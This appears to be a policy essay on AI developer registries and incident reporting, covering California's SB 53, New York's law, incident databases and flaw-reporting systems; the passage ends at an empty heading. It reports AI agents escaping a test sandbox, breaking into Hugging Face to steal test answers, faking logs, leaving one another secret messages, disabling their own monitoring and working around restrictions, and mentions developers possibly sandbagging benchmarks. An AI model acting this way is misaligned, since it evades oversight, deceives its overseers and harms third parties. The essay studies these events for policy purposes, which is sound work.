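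Guha and colleagues had warned that better methods would give smaller models the abilities of large ones, leaving registration thresholds out of date. Kaplan's figures support this prediction. Guha and colleagues also doubted that a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would work better, because researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk. A model can also cross such a threshold after its release, when somebody trains it further, prompts it differently or connects it to new tools. If registration depended on a benchmark score, a developer could adjust its model to do badly on that benchmark while keeping its abilities.

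Hadfield replies that she and her co-authors placed the threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there. They expected the threshold to move and never meant it to mark where danger begins. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold would require developers to register harmless models, but it does not answer Kaplan's evidence, because a government trying to monitor the frontier would want to know about a model that advanced it with less computing power.

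A lower threshold would help for a time. The European threshold would cover both companies' 2027 models. But as algorithms improved, it would have to keep falling, and each reduction would bring in older models that no longer matter much.

A registry could also select companies by how much they spend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a threshold such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties of a company above the threshold would cover its models however efficiently it had trained them. Birch would have to register if it spent enough, but a capable developer with a small budget would not.

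DIGIT can recommend a new threshold in its annual reports. Meanwhile, it could ask registered developers to list their most capable models, including those below 10^26 operations. DIGIT would then learn about Alder's new model, but Birch would still have no reason to file.

### Too many filings, or false ones

Guha and colleagues also doubt that officials could keep up. When they wrote in 2023, Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models. If even a small share of these had to be registered, officials would miss errors and might overlook the most important filing. This objection is weak against New York's registry, which will have only a few entries. It is stronger against the public register that Grabowicz and colleagues propose, because thousands of companies build products on other people's models.

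Evasion is harder to prevent. After the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues point out that officials have to decide whether a company that stays under a threshold is defeating the rule's purpose or serving it. The slower chips at least give buyers less performance, but a developer that keeps its training just under 10^26 operations may lose very little capability, if Kaplan is right about algorithms.

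Requiring customers to check that a model is registered would make unregistered models harder to sell. The check would not reveal false information in an entry. A bank, for example, can confirm that a model has a registration number, but not that the developer truthfully reported its computing power or test results.

Organizations may break a registry's rules if nobody enforces them, as happened with American clinical trials. Trial sponsors must record their results in a federal database, but Guha and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation in *Science* that found almost 55 percent of a sample of trials had violated the reporting rules. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, more than New York can charge an AI developer, but officials avoided using them.

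DIGIT will have so few developers to track that it should notice a missing statement, and it can check names, addresses and owners against other records. If it adds computing power or test results to the form, an auditor will need to examine the developer's training logs. An entry giving the auditor's conclusion would be more reliable than one repeating the developer's own figures. New York does not yet require such an audit. Illinois will require one from 2028, but its list of developers does not have to include the result.

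## Should a developer's known failures be published under its name?

New York's list will name the large frontier developers but not their models' failures. Developers have to report the most serious failures to state officials in confidence, under California's SB 53 since January 1, 2026, and under section 1422 of New York's law from January 1, 2027. Both laws use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, under which most failures count only if they cause serious harm.

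The deadlines differ, as the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the text from the New York State Legislature show.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, section 1422 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | DIGIT, the state's AI office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
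| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Can the public obtain the report through a records request? | No | No |
| Annual summary | From January 2027, without names | From January 2028, without names |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states require the developer to give the date, a short description of the incident, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the cause or any repair. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

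California's legislature justified the secrecy by finding that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Suppose New York's list names six developers, and DIGIT receives three incident reports in 2027. DIGIT's 2028 summary might report three incidents, two of which involved a model deceiving its developer. A hospital choosing among the six companies could not tell whether three of them had one failure each or one had all three. With so few companies, almost any detail could reveal which one was responsible, so DIGIT may have to make the summary very vague to keep the developers anonymous.

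### California's first year

Nobody outside government can yet tell how many incident reports, if any, California has received. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on SB 53 in August 2026, and the first annual summary is not due until January. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said at an August 10 hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

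The hearing was about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which had become public the month before. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the agent took more than 17,000 actions within hours. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with the usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

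A Cal OES official told the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception clause could apply, and it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

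The evidence of deception later grew stronger when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated and found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But it is still hard to show that a break-in with little financial damage "demonstrates" a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often needs a thorough investigation to know whether a failure meets these conditions, even though reports are meant to let officials start one.

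If Cal OES keeps to its reading, California's first summary may leave out the best-known AI failure of the year. *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026), a study of SB 53 that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It also concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

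That approach is weak on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wanted stronger federal rules, but the Hugging Face case largely fits that description. The victim published first, and Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of its poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

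Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53. The state's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Governor of California's announcement does not specify whether the public would see the additional reports.

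### What companies choose to publish

Because the law did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI largely decided what outsiders could learn about it. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Buyers and regulators can therefore learn about the agents from the findings, but little about the company's conduct, which they would also want to know about.

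By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

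These disclosures name the company and go well beyond what the state laws require, but the company chooses when to publish. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal in June.

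The company also chooses which failures to include. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Outsiders cannot tell how many other cases a company has left out, or whether it looked for them.

A buyer who compared companies by their published failures could easily draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI may have published 19 cases because its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents, because it searched harder, or because it was under more pressure to publish after July. Many companies publish nothing comparable. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University group regularly reported incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

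### Arguments for confidentiality

A compulsory public record could also penalize developers that search honestly for their failures. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious failures in a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and finds 15, while the other barely looks and finds 3. If the state published both counts, the careful developer would appear to have five times as many failures.

A legal duty to report does not remove this problem, since it covers only what the company discovers. The vague wording of present laws adds to it. If a report would bring bad publicity and lawsuits, a company has more reason to decide that a failure does not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that the government could learn from failures without penalizing companies for finding them.

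The other main argument against naming developers is security. An account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack on another company that has not fixed the same flaw. This is a good reason to withhold technical details for a time, but usually not to withhold the developer's name. An attacker who reads that a particular company's agents broke into another company's servers in July does not learn how they did it.

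### Arguments for naming

Buyers have the most direct use for developers' names. If a bank learns that a developer's agents have repeatedly ignored access limits, it can choose another supplier or deny the agents access to customer accounts. An anonymous summary may warn the bank about agents in general, but it would not help it choose a supplier.

Publishing names also lets outsiders see whether a company has had the same failure before. A regulator that holds confidential reports can see this too, but only if the company reported each failure to it. Without published names, insurers, injured people and other companies' safety teams would have to wait for the regulator to act.

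Outsiders could also check the regulator, as the state comptroller did with New York City's audits of hiring tools. A state auditor might get access to confidential incident reports, but journalists and academics could not. Public documents have already helped outsiders monitor OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused the company of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. The group could make this accusation because the promise was public.

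Arnold and Llerena favour confidentiality for trade secrets, but they also value public scrutiny. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers at universities and rival companies quickly identified the facts that mattered most, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and what instructions the agents had received. Most of these researchers do not work for a government, so they would not have seen a confidential report.

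### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation has long used confidential reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

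The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts can call a pilot with questions before they remove the names of people and airlines and add the report to a public database. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for it.

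NASA's confidential reporting programme for aviation has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that confidentiality and protection from punishment encourage people to report mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the programme prevents crashes, because aviation became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The database also cannot be used to measure how often each kind of mistake happens, because pilots choose what to report.

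Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot well because the report is one among thousands. The comparison with AI developers is weaker because an incident at one of six frontier developers would be much easier to recognise, even without the developer's name. An engineer at an AI company who sees a near miss and fears for their job may be a better parallel to the pilot.

Aviation also treats accidents differently from near misses. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline and the manufacturer. Federal law bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. AI regulators could similarly keep near misses confidential but name the developer when they publish failures that harmed outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face would then be public because it affected another company, even though nobody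 was injured.

### Public records of brokers and lenders

Financial regulators publish brokers' records under their names. Anyone can look up an American stockbroker in BrokerCheck, a free database run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's private regulator. An entry lists the broker's past employers, penalties from regulators, some criminal cases, and many customer complaints, including some unproven ones. The broker can add a reply.

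The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied these records in a 2019 paper. About 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The records therefore contained useful warnings, but employers and customers did not always act on them. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, yet 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

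The study does not show how advisers would have behaved if the records had been secret, so it cannot measure how much publishing them reduced misconduct. It does suggest that publishing a bad record is not enough to drive a repeat offender out of the market. AI buyers may do better, since large companies have staff to check their suppliers, but they have fewer suppliers to choose from.

The brokers' records also show the risk of making entries too easy to remove. Brokers can ask arbitrators to recommend deleting a customer's complaint, for example because it was false. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in a 2021 study that brokers who had won such deletions were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so many of the deleted complaints were probably useful warnings. FINRA tightened its rules in 2023, and many requests now need unanimous approval from three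 arbitrators.

Under a 2008 federal law, borrowers can use the register of mortgage lenders and loan officers to look up a loan officer's employment history and any disciplinary actions that regulators have publicly decided. This is fairer to the accused than publishing complaints, but borrowers don't learn of an accusation until a regulator has ruled on it. The delay would be a bigger problem in AI, where a model may be obsolete before officials finish investigating it.

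### Sharing reports between governments

Confidential reports would be more useful if regulators could compare them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators. Regulators could then notice if a developer reported a failure in one state but not another. DIGIT is well placed to try such an exchange because it is part of New York's financial regulator.

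New York's law lets DIGIT share incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention the summaries. The summaries may be the most valuable documents to share, because the models a company uses internally are often more capable than its public ones. Arnold and Llerena think such restrictions on sharing make little sense, since a warning about national security is of limited use if it stays within one state agency.

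A report could also be harder to keep secret once it crosses a state border. New York exempts the reports that DIGIT passes on, but only from New York's own public-records law. California's exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, so a copy from New York might need other legal protection. The mortgage register runs on a platform with federal confidentiality rules, but Congress wrote those rules for financial regulators, not for emergency agencies like Cal OES.

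The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by making the Commerce Department a national hub for incident reports. Developers would report to one office under one set of rules, and that office could compare incidents across the country. But the bill would displace the states' own reporting rules, so if the federal office overlooked a warning, the states might not have a copy.

The California and New York laws already let state officials accept reporting under an equally strict federal rule in place of state reporting. New York would still require a copy of each federal report when it is filed, while California would not. California's approach reduces paperwork, but New York's is safer because the state could notice if the federal government did nothing.

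The EU's AI Office could become another source. Arnold and Llerena point out that it will receive information relevant to American safety, and that the AI Act lets it share confidential material under agreements with other countries. None of these exchanges would help a buyer choose between developers, because the reports would stay inside governments.

### Publishing a name with safeguards

A regulator could name a developer before publishing the technical details of a failure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before releasing the technical details. In 2025 it began a trial of naming the company and product within about a week. This tells customers early that a problem exists while giving attackers little help. An AI registry could name the developer soon after an incident and add the technical account once the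 developer had fixed the flaw.

Publishing only confirmed failures is a stricter rule that protects developers from false accusations, but it depends on the regulator having enough investigators. At an office as new as DIGIT, the rule might leave the public record almost empty for years. Readers could mistake that for a good safety record unless DIGIT also published the number of cases it had not yet decided.

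A right of reply would let the developer correct mistakes and add context. On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. It said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Readers learn more from these two statements than from knowing only that the failures occurred.

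The entry should also record any repair and who checked it, since a developer may believe it has fixed a problem when it has not. It would also be useful to record who first noticed the failure. Readers could then distinguish a developer that finds its own mistakes from one that learns of them from the people harmed, which would partly answer the worry about punishing careful companies.

Put together, an entry for an imaginary company might look like this:

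| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and system | Larch AI, an unreleased coding model |
| What happened | On March 3, agents entered another company's server without permission |
| Who noticed | The other company |
| Status | The regulator confirmed the account on April 20 |
| Developer's reply | Larch accepts the account but denies that customer data was at risk |
| Repair | Larch cut off internet access on March 5; an outside auditor tested the change on May 12 |
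| Earlier entries | One similar failure the previous October |

The regulator should delete an entry that proves false, but a repaired failure should stay on the record with the date of the repair. Otherwise a company could fix the same kind of problem every year and always appear to have a clean history. Old entries might expire after a fixed period without a repeat. The regulator should also file entries under the company instead of the model, because developers replace models quickly while their security habits may last.

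Near misses need different treatment so that employees keep reporting them. The regulator could publish the lessons without names, as NASA does, and name the company only if the failure harmed an outsider or the company ignored a warning. For models used internally, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers base their public disclosures on the confidential summaries they already send to the states, with sensitive parts removed. This would take little extra work and would cover some of the risks that come before a failure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that incident reports miss these risks because the reports describe a failure but not the operations that led to it.

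New York may be able to try some of this without a new law. Section 1429 lets DIGIT consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, including for information about what happens after a critical safety incident. DIGIT might require a developer to publish a short account under its own name once the danger has passed. A developer could argue in court that this defeats the confidentiality of its original report. DIGIT would also have to decide whether to cover failures outside the legal definition of a critical safety incident. If it excluded them and read that definition as Cal OES does, another attack like the one on Hugging Face would still go unrecorded.

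## How could reports from the public be collected and checked?

Users and bystanders often see failures that a developer has missed or does not have to report. New York's law requires DIGIT, the state's AI office, to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. The reporting form must ask for the same details as a developer's report.

An outsider can easily date and describe an event, but may not know whether it meets the legal definition or involved internal use of a model. An office worker whose software malfunctions is unlikely to know which model it uses, let alone whether training that model took more than 10^26 operations.

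Under New York's law, DIGIT "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" the public's. California's SB 53 sets the same rule for Cal OES, the state's emergency agency. This discretion lets a small office set aside frivolous reports. But New York's annual summary will cover only incidents that DIGIT has reviewed, and the reports themselves are confidential, so the public won't learn from DIGIT about any report it doesn't review.

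Most of the problems people have with AI fall outside both channels. Suppose an AI assistant invents figures in a small firm's tax return, or a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. The invented figures cause no injury. The self-harm may lead to a death, but the case probably still would not qualify, because the model had not escaped anyone's control or contributed to a catastrophe as the law defines one.

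New York requires every frontier developer to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact the company, but it does not require the company to answer or to keep a record of what people tell it.

### Databases built from the news

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help maintain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named contributors supplied 84 percent of the submissions, and the remaining submissions were anonymous. Most contributors send in news articles they happen to read, although some search for cases or submit court filings, academic papers and social media posts. The form asks for a source's web address, so it does not suit someone who has told no one else about a problem.

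*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how editors turn these sources into entries. A "report" is a source document, and an "incident" is the event it describes. If ten newspapers cover a chatbot's failure and the victim later sues, editors should attach the ten articles and the court filing to one incident. Before creating a new incident, they search the existing ones by company, product, place and distinctive phrases.

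The editor then asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is normally an "issue", which the database keeps separate from incidents.

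Each incident record has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, those harmed and the system involved. For example, if a law firm files a brief containing cases that a chatbot invented, the firm is the deployer and the chatbot's maker is the developer.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that relies on software instead of editors. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else, then check whether each is already in the monitor. The OECD does not verify the articles. In September 2025, it was still developing a way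 for people to submit cases directly.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit filed six months later may appear as a new incident. When they searched for American cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

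Both collections also miss many harms, because someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and tell a journalist or a court. They are likely to include a shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking customer, but unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Editors' and readers' interests also change. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's coverage into 14 themes and found that some lost attention relative to others over time, though those harms did not necessarily become rarer.

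### A developer's page

The AI Incident Database already has pages for individual companies, listing the incidents in which each was the developer, the deployer or both. Among the sources described here, these pages come closest to a public record of a named developer's failures. A hospital choosing a supplier could read one today, while the official reports in New York and California remain secret.

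But the entries are allegations, and the editors do not decide whether they are true. A developer's page can also include crimes that other people committed with its product, such as a fraud using a cloned voice. A long page may mean that a company makes unreliable models, that criminals often use its products, or that journalists write about it often. Atherton and McGregor warn that the totals depend on how editors label entries and may change when they revise old ones. The page also lists other organisations that appear in the same incidents, but this is not evidence that they worked together.

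Some failures are not listed on any model developer's page because nobody has identified the model. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for unknown generative AI tools. It includes San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit against 16 websites accused of making pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent.

Editors can attach a company's or regulator's response to an incident, but they don't test whether a fix worked, and they often lack technical detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) therefore proposes a specialised collection of incidents involving AI agents, with required fields for how the agent was built, how it failed and what controls it had. The collection covers selected public events, so its totals could not measure how often agents fail.

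*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) observes that voluntary projects do most of the incident reporting, and suggests that governments support them as a check on what companies report. DIGIT could do this cheaply. For example, if a developer reported nothing in a year when the database listed five serious failures of its models, the office could ask the developer about those failures.

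### Reporting a flaw before it does harm

News-based databases mostly record failures after they have hurt someone. A flaw report can come earlier, because it describes a reproducible problem whether or not it has caused harm. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed three changes to encourage such reports: a standard form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected.

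A researcher who discovers a string of text that makes several companies' chatbots ignore their safety training would have to find and fill in each company's form separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

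FLARE-AI is an attempt to build both the reporting form and the system for routing reports. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because holding such images may be a crime, even as evidence.

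Only six fields are required, but an expert can fill in up to 30. The optional fields matter because a model's name is rarely enough to find a fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the location, and whether the person used the company's website, its programming interface or another firm's product.

FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers, and the reporter chooses among dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. One submission goes to every chosen recipient in a format their software can read. The system keeps no central copy by default, so it holds no store of unrepaired flaws for an attacker to steal.

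The group consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs.

Researchers need legal protection that a reporting form cannot provide. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which researchers have to do to look for flaws. Under a safe harbor, the company would promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed stated rules, such as leaving other people's data alone and giving the company time to fix the flaw. A promise limited to ordinary security bugs would not protect someone who showed that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, so the 2025 proposal recommended that companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws.

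### The model of software security

Software engineers solved part of this problem with a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each flaw gets a unique number, so the maker, its customers and security firms know they are discussing the same one. Each entry also names the product, so a company can check whether software it uses has a known flaw. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and MITRE, an American non-profit, handles disputes. A separate scoring system rates severity from 0 to 10.

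Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure of flaws by outsiders made software companies release fixes much faster. That is good evidence for setting up similar disclosure for AI, but AI flaws are harder to list. A given version of a program usually either contains a bug or does not, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer once in fifty attempts. Most people also use models that run on the developer's computers, where the developer can change them without telling anyone. An outsider who then fails to reproduce a flaw cannot tell whether the developer has fixed it.

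### Lessons from medicine and transport

Regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft have collected reports of harm for decades, partly because tests before sale could not reveal every danger. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "adverse event" system for AI. It reviews 21 studies of such systems and compares the design of 11 reporting schemes in medicine, transport and digital security.

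Schemes that depend on volunteers miss many events, even when the law protects people who report. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore make reporting compulsory for the main AI developers, which know most about their systems, and voluntary for everyone else. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise requires medical device manufacturers to report serious problems and lets doctors and patients report them voluntarily. The two sources complement each other because a manufacturer may not hear of a harm and a patient may not recognise its cause.

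Too many trivial reports can take up the time that staff need for serious ones. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches, safety-critical failures and malicious behaviour by a model, and review the list regularly. The FDA also started narrowly with Sentinel, its programme for monitoring medical products, and widened the criteria as its systems matured.

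A narrow threshold still has to cover the right events. California's threshold did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to state officials. The threshold that Gailmard and colleagues suggest almost certainly would have, because the attack was a security breach. They acknowledge that their list would leave out less dramatic harms such as bias, so the voluntary channel would have to cover those. That works only if somebody reads the reports, which New York's "may review" wording does not guarantee.

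They would also use existing agencies where possible. A patient harmed by an AI diagnostic tool could report it through the FDA's system for medical devices, and the FDA would alert other relevant agencies. This avoids building a new bureaucracy for every industry. But a general chatbot has no single regulator, and a user who asks it about a rash, a tax return and a divorce could have three agencies to choose from.

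Outside researchers can help review the reports. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998, investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed. All 11 schemes that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public at least some access to their data. New York plans to publish only anonymous totals, which would not let outside researchers investigate individual cases.

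In 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommended a similar mixture of compulsory, voluntary and citizen reporting. It also proposed an agency to investigate incidents and recommend safety improvements. Such an agency would fill a gap in citizen reports, because members of the public can usually describe what went wrong but not why.

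### One report from start to finish

No institution yet takes a report from the public through every stage, but the proposals fit together reasonably well. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI office assistant made by Rowan, an imaginary company, to rename a folder of invoices. The assistant deletes the invoices instead, and she reports this to a registry.

A person filing a report gives the date, the product and what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that people mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. For example, a user might know the date, estimate that 400 invoices are gone and not know which version of the model she was using. The registry gives each report a number so that it can link later information to the same case.

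Staff then look for duplicates and find 30 similar complaints. If two come from colleagues describing the same deletion, they are one incident. The rest come from different customers who lost different files, so they are separate incidents that may share a cause. The registry should keep a record of each incident so that people can see how many customers lost files, and link the records so that the pattern is visible.

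Next, a tester tries to reproduce the failure with the same product and a folder of dummy invoices. If the assistant deletes files in 2 percent of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has a 67 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After 150 attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If the tester never sees the failure, the registry should therefore record the result as "not reproduced", with the number of attempts, and not as evidence that the bookkeeper was mistaken.

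The registry sends Rowan the report and sets a deadline for its reply. Rowan checks its logs, which the registry cannot see, and finds that a recent update let the assistant delete files without asking. The registry would publish the entry after the deadline even if Rowan did not reply, since otherwise a company could block an entry by staying silent.

Reviewers then rate the severity. FLARE-AI asks for two ratings, one for the harm to an individual and one for the harm to society, because academics pointed out that some flaws look minor until millions of people encounter them. A chatbot that flatters its users is an example. The harm to the bookkeeper is rated moderate because she has a backup, but the harm to society is rated higher because many businesses use the assistant and some have no backup.

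The published entry would separate what the bookkeeper alleged, what the tester confirmed and what Rowan replied. It would name Rowan, subject to the arguments about naming developers. Until Rowan had fixed the fault, it would leave out any detail that could help an attacker.

Reproducing a reported failure is a lot of work when the report concerns only one folder of invoices. A registry with few staff could reproduce only the severe reports and those that arrive in clusters, and store the rest. Stored reports still have some value, because a new complaint about deleted files is stronger evidence of a recurring problem when 29 earlier ones are on record.

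### Why the number of reports misleads

If the registry holds 200 reports about Rowan and 50 about Willow, a smaller rival, comparing only these counts could mislead a buyer.

| | Rowan | Willow |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 50 |
| Users | 500 million | 20 million |
| Reports per million users | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Share of failures that users report | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| Estimated failures | 20,000 | 500 |
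| Estimated failures per million users | 40 | 25 |

Rowan has four times as many reports as Willow, but Willow has 6.25 times as many per user. Suppose Willow sells mainly to programmers, who notice failures and have a button for reporting them, while most of Rowan's users just close the window. If Willow's users report 10 percent of failures and Rowan's report only 1 percent, Rowan has the higher failure rate per user. The same is true whenever Willow's users are more than 6.25 times as likely as Rowan's to report a failure.

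A registry will rarely know these percentages, but it could estimate them by surveying users, or by having an auditor search a sample of a company's logs for failures and check how many were reported. The number of users is also a crude measure of use, because someone who runs an assistant all day gives it many more chances to fail than someone who opens it once a month.

Mengesha and colleagues separate these influences with methods from epidemiology. In their main example, they estimated how often American users discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot, and in how many of those conversations the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

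| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60 percent | 33 percent |

The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell by almost half. Each conversation had probably become safer, though someone counting only the failures would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. But the total harm may still have grown, and the total matters more to a health service than the rate does.

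These are rough estimates. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who showed signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models responded well in difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots and users were similar to OpenAI's. When they allowed for uncertainty in the figures, they estimated a 59 percent probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. In 32 percent of their simulations, the figures were too close to classify.

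Their method is more reliable for tracking one kind of harm over time than for ranking companies. If users report the same small share of failures every year, the missing reports do not distort the trend. But a widely reported lawsuit may raise that share by prompting thousands of people to report problems they would previously have ignored. The method also works poorly for deliberate attacks. Attackers do not publish how often they try, and Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

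Developers have the usage figures that a registry needs but seldom publish them. DIGIT might use its registration form to ask each large frontier developer for its number of users or conversations. It should then publish rates as ranges, list the assumptions alongside them, and avoid ranking developers.

### False reports, AI-written reports and privacy

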